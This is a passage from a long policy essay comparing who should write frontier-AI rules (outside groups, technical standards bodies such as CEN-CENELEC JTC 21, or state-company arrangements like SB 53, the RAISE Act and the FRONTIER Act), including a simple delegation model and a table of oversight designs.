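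Most of the interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Aidan Gomez of Cohere meant when he spoke of a cartel. Most did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues also warn readers against concluding that it had.

The counts show which channels a small group of informed people worried about, but they don't measure influence. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. This made it easier for interviewees to speak freely about industry, but many of them worked for organisations that compete with those companies for policymakers' attention. Wei and colleagues also cite some harder evidence on the scale of advocacy, a count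 in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news articles instead of interviews. It drew up 27 patterns of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or contentious interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The total partly reflects what journalists chose to write about, and breaking a privacy law does not in itself influence who writes future laws.

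### From a proposal to a law

The safety framework is probably the best example of an outsiders' idea that became a legal requirement. On 26 September 2023 METR, then named ARC Evals, proposed what it called a responsible scaling policy. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy has five components:

- Limits: the test results that would show it is unsafe to go on making models more capable.
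- Protections: the safeguards that keep the present level of risk acceptable.
- Evaluation: the procedures for spotting a dangerous ability early.
- Response: a readiness to pause if a model passes the limits and the safeguards cannot quickly catch up.
- Accountability: ways for others to check that the company follows the policy and does not rewrite it in haste.

For example, a developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon would stop building more powerful models until it could secure the weights against theft.

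METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough. It hoped they would give companies and regulators some practice before mandatory rules arrived, and it expected outsiders to ask for stricter standards than developers had imposed on themselves.

Companies took up the idea quickly. Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September, a week before METR's post, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). METR says it introduced the concept, and it had already been discussing it with several parties. So the design seems to have come from an outsider, though a company wrote the first official text. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one.

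The companies also changed the design. By December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve published frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, and that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. METR had foreseen part of this problem in 2023. It would have let a careful developer continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, but only after the developer had exhausted the alternatives. The developer would then have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

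Legislators came to the idea indirectly. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the next bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and the EU code had included a similar requirement since July.

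In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but complained that not all of them reported enough. Large developers must now comply with the framework they publish, which has to explain, among other things, how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. They also may not mislead the public about whether they are complying. However, each developer still chooses its own thresholds, and these provisions don't require it to pause. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before passing the bill. New York's bill lost the same duty after fierce opposition, although Illinois has kept it.

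CSIS finds this pattern across the American states, where modest bills that mirror what companies already do have passed and the most demanding ones have failed. Company adoption therefore seems to have helped METR's idea become law while limiting what the law requires. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw Anthropic's policy as a company setting the agenda for regulation. They have a point, even though the idea came from outside, because legislators mostly required the parts that companies had been willing to keep.

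### Two declarations from 2018

Other outsiders did not design their rules around what companies would accept. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration of May 2018, on discrimination by machine-learning systems. They based it on international human rights law. Under the declaration, companies should identify the discrimination their systems might cause, act to prevent it, and publish what they found and did. Governments should give the people harmed an effective remedy and hold someone responsible.

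Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed the declaration, but the big AI developers did not adopt it as company policy. Access Now also tried working from inside the Partnership on AI but resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

More than 500 people took part in the workshops and consultations behind the Montréal Declaration. It has ten principles, including respect for autonomy, equity and prudence, and any person or organisation can sign it. Signing commits a company to little, because principles this broad rarely determine what it must do in a particular case. The Toronto Declaration is more demanding because it is tied to existing rights and remedies.

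Several things could explain why companies took up METR's proposal and not the Toronto Declaration. METR consulted companies beforehand and let each set its own limits. Its proposal also dealt with a future catastrophe, which a company could plan for without admitting present wrongdoing. A company that followed the Toronto Declaration would have had to look for discrimination in products it was already selling and publish the results, which its opponents could then use in court. Companies' preferences are a poor guide to which text was better. If the argument about conflicts of interest is right, one would expect companies to neglect the rules that would burden them most.

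### Access, cost and votes

The usual objection to letting outsiders write the rules, that they don't know enough, is stronger for some rules than for others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the public versions of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. All three companies had reduced their errors by the following year. Outsiders could set a maximum error rate for such a product without seeing its code.

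Rules about unreleased models depend more on what companies choose to share. METR could write usefully about testing such models because companies had let it examine some of theirs, which they could have refused to do. The best remedy is a legal right of access, because without one the outsiders who know most will tend to be those whom companies are willing to let in.

Another objection is that outsiders lose nothing if their rule turns out badly. A campaign group that delays a useful medical system loses no sales, and it may attract more donations by sounding the alarm. CSIS reports that, according to experts, even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. But companies don't suffer all the harm from their mistakes either, since most victims of a disaster caused by a lax rule would be other people. Companies have good reason to notice when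 a rule is needlessly expensive, and outsiders have better reason to notice when it is too weak, so companies deserve most attention when they complain about expense, and outsiders when they complain about weakness.

Amnesty International and METR are unelected, but so is Anthropic's board, and an outsider's draft binds nobody until a company adopts it or a legislature enacts it. This is a fair answer to the objection that outsiders lack a democratic mandate, as long as legislators examine the draft. It is less convincing when they hand the details to experts and approve whatever comes back.

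### Who pays the outsiders

The most awkward objection to outsiders is that many of them depend on money from the industry or from a few donors. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that at four leading universities, more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. In a 2023 study of research on language processing, Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues found that industry's presence among authors had nearly tripled between 2017 and 2022. Both counts largely predate the surge of investment that followed ChatGPT, so they are poor guides to the position in 2026. The second also measures authorship rather than funding.

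Campaign groups and research institutes have similar ties. According to The Intercept, a Microsoft grant first funded the Data & Society Research Institute, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded the AI Now Institute. Recipients of such money don't always agree with the companies. In AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West, one of the institute's leaders, complains that OpenAI asks for regulation only of models above a threshold that excludes everything it already sells. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published their test, and Microsoft's program was one of the three they tested. Funding may affect which critics can afford to continue more than it changes anyone's mind. As one interviewee told Wei and colleagues, companies can support people who already share their views.

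Groups that refuse company money often rely on one or two rich donors instead. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded much of the work on AI safety. Most of that money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. CSIS notes that some of the civil society groups active on both the EU code and American state bills had the same philanthropic funders. Support for a bill from ten groups is weaker evidence of broad agreement if one foundation pays most of their salaries.

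Personal ties also made METR less of an outsider to the industry than Amnesty International was. METR credits much of its proposal's intellectual content to Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. These ties don't make the proposal a bad one, and they may even help explain why companies found it workable.

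Outsiders can have interests of their own even when nobody in the AI industry pays them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and many other professions, all of which might try to sway a regulator. A newspaper publisher that wants strict limits on training data may be right about copyright, but it is not neutral. Disclosing funding takes little effort and helps readers allow for such interests. A panel whose members have different funders would help more, provided that no member could choose the others.

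## The case for rules written by technical standards bodies

Technical standards bodies put companies and outsiders on the same committees and make both follow a written procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write international AI standards, and CEN and CENELEC write European ones. All four are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Companies, universities and campaign groups take part mainly by joining a national body.

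A good standard turns a vague legal duty into something a laboratory can test. EU law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. Under the European toy standard, a part is too small if it fits entirely inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide. Legislators did not have to choose the diameter, and any toymaker can repeat the test.

### From proposal to vote

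At ISO and IEC, a standard usually goes through these steps:

1. A national body or an existing committee proposes the standard. On a large committee, work begins if two thirds of the countries voting approve and at least five promise to send experts.
2. National bodies nominate experts to a working group, where an editor assembles their contributions into a draft.
3. The committee sends the draft to the national bodies for comment and must answer what they send back. It revises the text until it reaches consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. Consensus does not require unanimity.
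4. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the result. It passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies vote once more on the final text.

CEN and CENELEC also put drafts through a public enquiry and a formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry without belonging to the national body. The formal vote takes each country's population into account. Once a European standard passes, every national body must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard, whereas a country can ignore an ISO standard.

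Standards bodies can depart from their usual procedure under pressure. With the AI standards running late, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six drafts. Several committee members warned that this faster process could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

### What the procedure offers

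In the fullest recent defence of standards, *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) call private standards a "second-best" way to govern AI, and argue that an ideal regulator, both expert and democratically accountable, is not available. They think that standards bodies, compared with existing governments, make better use of people who work with the technology, respond faster when it changes, and reach across borders more easily. They concede that standards are voluntary, that industry can capture the process, and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, but believe good institutional design and some government support can keep these problems manageable.

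Standards committees also have an advantage over a company writing its own rules, because competitors check each other. If one company proposes a test that only its own product could pass, the others will object. This works less well when the companies share an interest. None has a commercial reason to object to a cheap requirement that protects no one, so the committee needs outsiders who will object.

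International reach matters because world trade rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Many European standards are adopted directly from ISO or IEC. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, cites the standards bodies' own figures, which put the share at 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's. A company can then design a product once and sell it in many countries. This also lets whoever wrote the international text influence European law without attending a European meeting.

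### What a company gains by following a standard

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the Act gives little detail on how. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail in harmonised standards, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It has five working groups and more than 200 experts.

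After JTC 21 finishes a standard and the national bodies approve it, the Commission checks it against the Act. If it passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

If two companies sell hiring software and only one follows the harmonised standard on data, that company is presumed to meet the Act's data requirements, and an inspector who doubts this has to overcome the presumption. The other company must show for itself that its method satisfies the Act, even if its data is better. For some biometric systems, following the standards also lets a company assess its own product instead of hiring an outside assessor. So although harmonised standards are voluntary, most companies will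 probably follow them.

The European Commission can veto these standards but does not write them. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it could not interfere in technical content that met the legal requirements. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate.

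At the time of that reply, the Commission had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Until standards exist for general-purpose models, the EU code of practice serves in their place.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known finished AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023. An organisation that follows it must write an AI policy, say who is responsible for what, and assess both the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society. It must then choose safeguards, compare them with the 38 listed in an annex, and justify leaving out any of those. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation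 does all this.

The standard sets no maximum error rate and no test that an AI system must pass. An auditor of a company that makes hiring software would look for evidence that the company had assessed the risk of discrimination, decided what to do about it, and carried out that decision. Two certified companies could therefore sell programs with very different error rates.

Standards that focus on a company's processes can reasonably be defended, because a single limit on errors would make no sense for both a film recommender and a cancer scanner, and a company that never looks for problems is unlikely to fix them. But a certificate is evidence about the company's management, and a customer who takes it as proof that a product is safe has misread it. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an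 outcome harder".

American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard for the AI Act, according to an expert on the committee. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international text was also the editor for this item in JTC 21. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. The standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition of risk, the expert said, a company could have balanced its profits against other people's rights.

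JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The dispute held up the work for more than a year. The outcome is good evidence that large companies can lose in a standards committee, though they lost because a law already existed and the Commission was willing to enforce it. According to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition of risk on the international committee, where no such law applied.

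### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. They identified 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
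| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group adds the first two rows and concludes that corporate interests make up 55 per cent of the people it found. Counting consultants as corporate is debatable, but they do not have to disclose their clients. The larger weakness is that the list is incomplete, and the group could not confirm everyone on it. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the corporate share could range from 39 per cent, if none of the 57 missing people worked for companies or consultancies, to 68 per cent, if all of them did.

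A survey by JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness suggests the opposite, though neither count settles who has the majority. The group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed, but the people most interested in diversity may also have been more likely to answer, and a self-employed consultant could tick "independent". The full results are on a platform that requires a login.

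The number of people on a standards committee may matter less than how much time they can spend on the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, and national bodies charge membership fees. Someone from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. A large company can pay an employee to spend years on a standard, while a campaign group may have one person covering several committees.

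The EU tries to offset this by funding four organisations. The European Commission puts the average annual grants at about €1.65 million for the one representing small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. The total of roughly €4.2 million covers all standards work, from toys to lifts. The four have no vote on the final text, but they do have some influence. The small-business organisation, SBS, leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) shows that SBS and its allies want even stronger representation.

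### Do companies vote as blocs?

Industry responds to these figures by saying that companies do not vote. Experts in a working group speak for themselves, and only national bodies vote on a finished draft. Each national body agrees on its position in a committee at home, and the head of its delegation must then present that position, whatever their employer wants. On this view, an engineer from Google speaks on the committee as an engineer rather than for Google, and it would be strange to write AI standards without engineers.

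The rules make it hard for a company to dictate a vote, but they do not stop it from joining several national bodies. A company with offices in ten countries can help form ten national positions, while a small German company helps form one. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had all raised their hands to make much the same point, and turned out to "have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts from different countries defend comments by colleagues at the same company.

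Colleagues may agree because they are right. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what. But the reply focuses on the final vote, when most of the wording is already settled. A company with one of fifty seats on a national committee has little influence through voting, but it can have a good deal if one of its employees is among only five people writing the draft. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Requiring every participant to declare an employer and any paying clients would take little effort and would make the industry's claim testable.

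### How much bias is acceptable?

The case for leaving rules to engineers is strongest when everyone agrees on the aim and only the method is in doubt. That is nearly true of preventing children from choking on toys, but not of preventing discrimination.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate program picks those 100 people for interview, so a woman's chance of an interview is only two thirds of a man's. That fails the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978. Under that rule, the lower rate should be at least 80 per cent of the higher. The program could pass by also picking eight unqualified women, or by turning away ten qualified men. An engineer can calculate how much each choice reduces accuracy. Which choice is fair depends partly on why fewer women count as qualified. If the employer's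 definition of "qualified" favours unbroken careers, for instance, an accurate program will repeat an old disadvantage.

The AI Act requires the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but does not choose between these measures and leaves much of the rest to standards. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that under the first draft of the law, standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making and would face value-laden choices with little experience of fundamental rights.

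If a standards committee tells companies to measure bias and set their own limit, it leaves the decision to the companies being regulated. Defenders of standards can fairly answer that legislators wrote "acceptable" and somebody has to define it, or each company will do so alone until a court intervenes years later. It would be better for the standards body to define ways to measure bias, and for an elected or publicly accountable body to decide which measure applies and how much bias is too much. Engineers would still influence the result, because it is hard to set a limit on something nobody knows how to measure.

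### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies earn much of their income by selling their texts. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. Having to pay is a nuisance when a standard is optional, but a more serious problem when it helps determine what the law requires.

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 5 March 2024. It had held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and it now added that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because people must be able to find out what the law is. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*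 calls the decision a landmark. The judges did not decide whether the standards were still under copyright.

Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that the ruling raised immediate doubts about how standards bodies would pay for their work. When the Commission later agreed to release some international standards too, ISO and IEC sued. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones. The distinction matters a great deal where a European standard is mostly ISO text.

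The ruling has changed little for AI so far because it covers only standards whose references the European Commission has published, and in February 2026 there were none for the AI Act. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law, so it must keep them confidential where release would harm the standards bodies commercially. The public therefore gains the right to read a standard free of charge only after the committee has finished debating it. The enquiry allows earlier comment but does not show who proposed which wording.

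Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about this secrecy led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry. In April 2026, the Ombudsman pointed out that the 2024 ruling left open whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness. In October, the Commission had proposed a new law on European standards, which Parliament and the member states still have to agree on. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists access to harmonised standards among the problems behind the revision.

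## The case for dividing the work between the state and the companies

A state can write part of a rule and leave the rest to the company that has to follow it. This is meant to draw on the company's knowledge without letting it decide how strict the rule should be. The designs differ mainly in the state's role, which may be to approve each company's rules, require a plan, or license a third party to regulate.

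### Three designs

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes a system called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own conduct, and a government agency either approves them or sends them back as too weak. Once approved, the rules bind that company by law. Its own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and they must tell the agency if managers overrule them. Government inspectors mostly check that these staff are competent and independent, and the state can punish the company for breaking the rules it wrote. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that an agency and a company might become too close, so they wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the agency and take part in the negotiations. The agency has to read and judge every company's rules, which would be impractical for all the restaurants in a country but may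 be practical for half a dozen AI companies.

Management-based regulation requires less of the agency. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in a 2003 article of that name, distinguished three points at which a regulator can step in. It can require a particular technology, limit the resulting harm, or, as in management-based regulation, require the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Under this third approach, American meat processors must work out where contamination could enter, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, check that they are met and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer thought planning duties made most sense where companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and where the harm is hard to measure. Catastrophic risks from AI clearly meet the second condition, but it is less clear that AI meets the first, since the leading companies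 build rather similar models.

There is some evidence that requiring companies to plan changes what they do. Several American states have required factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals, though Massachusetts did not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants and reported in 2007 that toxic releases fell more where such laws applied. She followed the same plants over time, which accounts for lasting differences between them, but states with planning laws may also have been tightening other rules.

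*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes adding private regulators as a third party. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and licenses private firms to achieve it. Each company must hire one of these firms to write detailed requirements, monitor the company and penalise breaches. The government audits the private regulators against that outcome. Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements, and leaving the requirements to industry gives value judgements to people whom nobody elected. They expect competition to push private regulators to invest in better tools, such as software that constantly samples a bank's transactions. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a regulator.

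A regulatory market works best when the outcome it targets happens often enough to measure. Suppose one regulator's clients approve 1,000 fraudulent payments in a million and another's approve 2,000. The government can soon tell which regulator is better. But suppose a careful regulator holds the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.1 per cent and a careless one lets it reach 1 per cent. After five years, the careless regulator would still have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record. The government would have to judge each regulator's precautions directly, which is much harder to do from outside.

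Private assessors may also have too few customers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Hadfield and Clark accept that their design will not suit every case.

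### How much freedom to leave the company

Economists call this the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström put in its standard form in the late 1970s. A simple version of the problem shows what a legal minimum can add.

Suppose a rule's strictness is a number, s, and the best strictness, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Society loses (s − t)², so a rule twice as far from t does four times as much harm. The company knows t but wants every rule weaker than the best one by a fixed amount b, its bias. Strictness can fall below 0, as it might if a company's rule excused conduct that ordinary law would have stopped.

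An outsider who knows nothing about t does best by writing 0.5, the average value of t. Society's expected loss is then the average of (0.5 − t)² across the range, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. A company left to itself always writes t − b, so society always loses b². The company therefore writes the better rule only if b is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.289.

Now let the state set a floor, f, and let the company write anything at or above it. When t is above f + b, the company's preferred rule clears the floor and society loses b² as before. When t is lower, the company writes f and society loses (f − t)². Averaging over all values of t gives an expected loss of

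(f³ + b³)/3 + (1 − f − b)b²

As the floor f rises, this loss changes at a rate of f² − b². The loss therefore falls until f reaches b and rises after that, so the best floor equals the bias. At that floor, the loss is b² − 4b³/3 for any bias up to 0.5.

| Company's bias | Outsider writes 0.5 | Company writes alone | Company writes above a floor equal to its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
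| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.35, a company writing alone does worse than an outsider who knows nothing, but a company writing above a floor does better than either. If the best strictness is 0.5, the company wants to write 0.15, but the floor holds it to 0.35. If the best strictness is 0.9, the company writes 0.55. The floor does harm when very little strictness is needed. If the best strictness is 0.1, for example, the rule is 0.25 too strict. At a bias of 0.5, the company never chooses to go above the floor, so the state might as well write the whole rule.

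The calculation assumes that the state knows the company's bias, but a rough idea is enough. With a true bias of 0.35, any floor between about 0.09 and 0.55 leaves a smaller loss than the outsider's rule. Enforcement matters more, because a company that ignores the floor goes back to causing a loss of 0.123. The arrangement therefore beats the outsider's rule only if the company obeys the floor at least 69 per cent of the time.

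The least realistic assumption is that outsiders know nothing. An outsider who could find out only whether the best strictness was above or below 0.5 would write 0.25 or 0.75. The expected loss would then be 1/48, or about 0.021, which is less than a third of the loss with a minimum standard. A legal right to inspect the companies could therefore be worth more than a minimum standard, and as outsiders learn more, there is less reason to leave the companies any discretion.

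### Who writes, who checks and who can stop a release

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Nobody has to approve the framework, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is mostly management-based regulation, with the punishment from enforced self-regulation but not the approval. Each company still sets its own risk thresholds, so the law does not set a floor in the model's sense.

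New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. Once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

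The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide the work more finely. Each large developer would still write its own framework, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements and review them every year. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had followed its framework. One that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need an evaluator licensed by the department. The evaluator would judge whether the framework was good enough and report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months.

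The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, but a court could lift the order at that stage only if the company argued that the law was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

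In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would give the department much less power. Evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the companies they checked, provided the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim does think the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

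| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Leaked Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail | The company | The company | The company, above a federal minimum | The company |
| Who checks | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general and a new state office | Outside auditors, plus licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Evaluators who certify themselves |
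| Who can stop a release | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department asks |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Bill in the House | Anthropic has promised changes |

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the court in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared the procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the order should come before the argument. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified.

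Anthropic's fear of arbitrary use has some basis. Mowshowitz thinks that in the case of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the government acted without a formal procedure and argued its case afterward. But the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this fear. It requires written reasons, sets expiry dates, and bars every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the same ground. A company would lose some weeks of business if a suspension were mistaken, but if a court took too long to rule, a catastrophe might already have happened. For risks of that size, a short order with a quick hearing seems the better choice.

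OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 is at the other extreme. According to Khan, it would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. Hashim expects this to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, though one could argue from the word "new" that existing laws would survive. The ban has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the largest would have until a year after the first evaluator was licensed to hire an evaluator. Khan warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal, with state law gone before its federal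 replacement was working. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the ban until the federal checks had begun.

The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face hack, for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its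 sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses of that Congress (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's position has also changed. Cimino said the company would rewrite its language on state laws to make clear that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a developer's ability to shut a model down. In late November Amodei published principles for legislation that go beyond the leaked draft, for example by calling for a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

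### Does the law reward vague promises?

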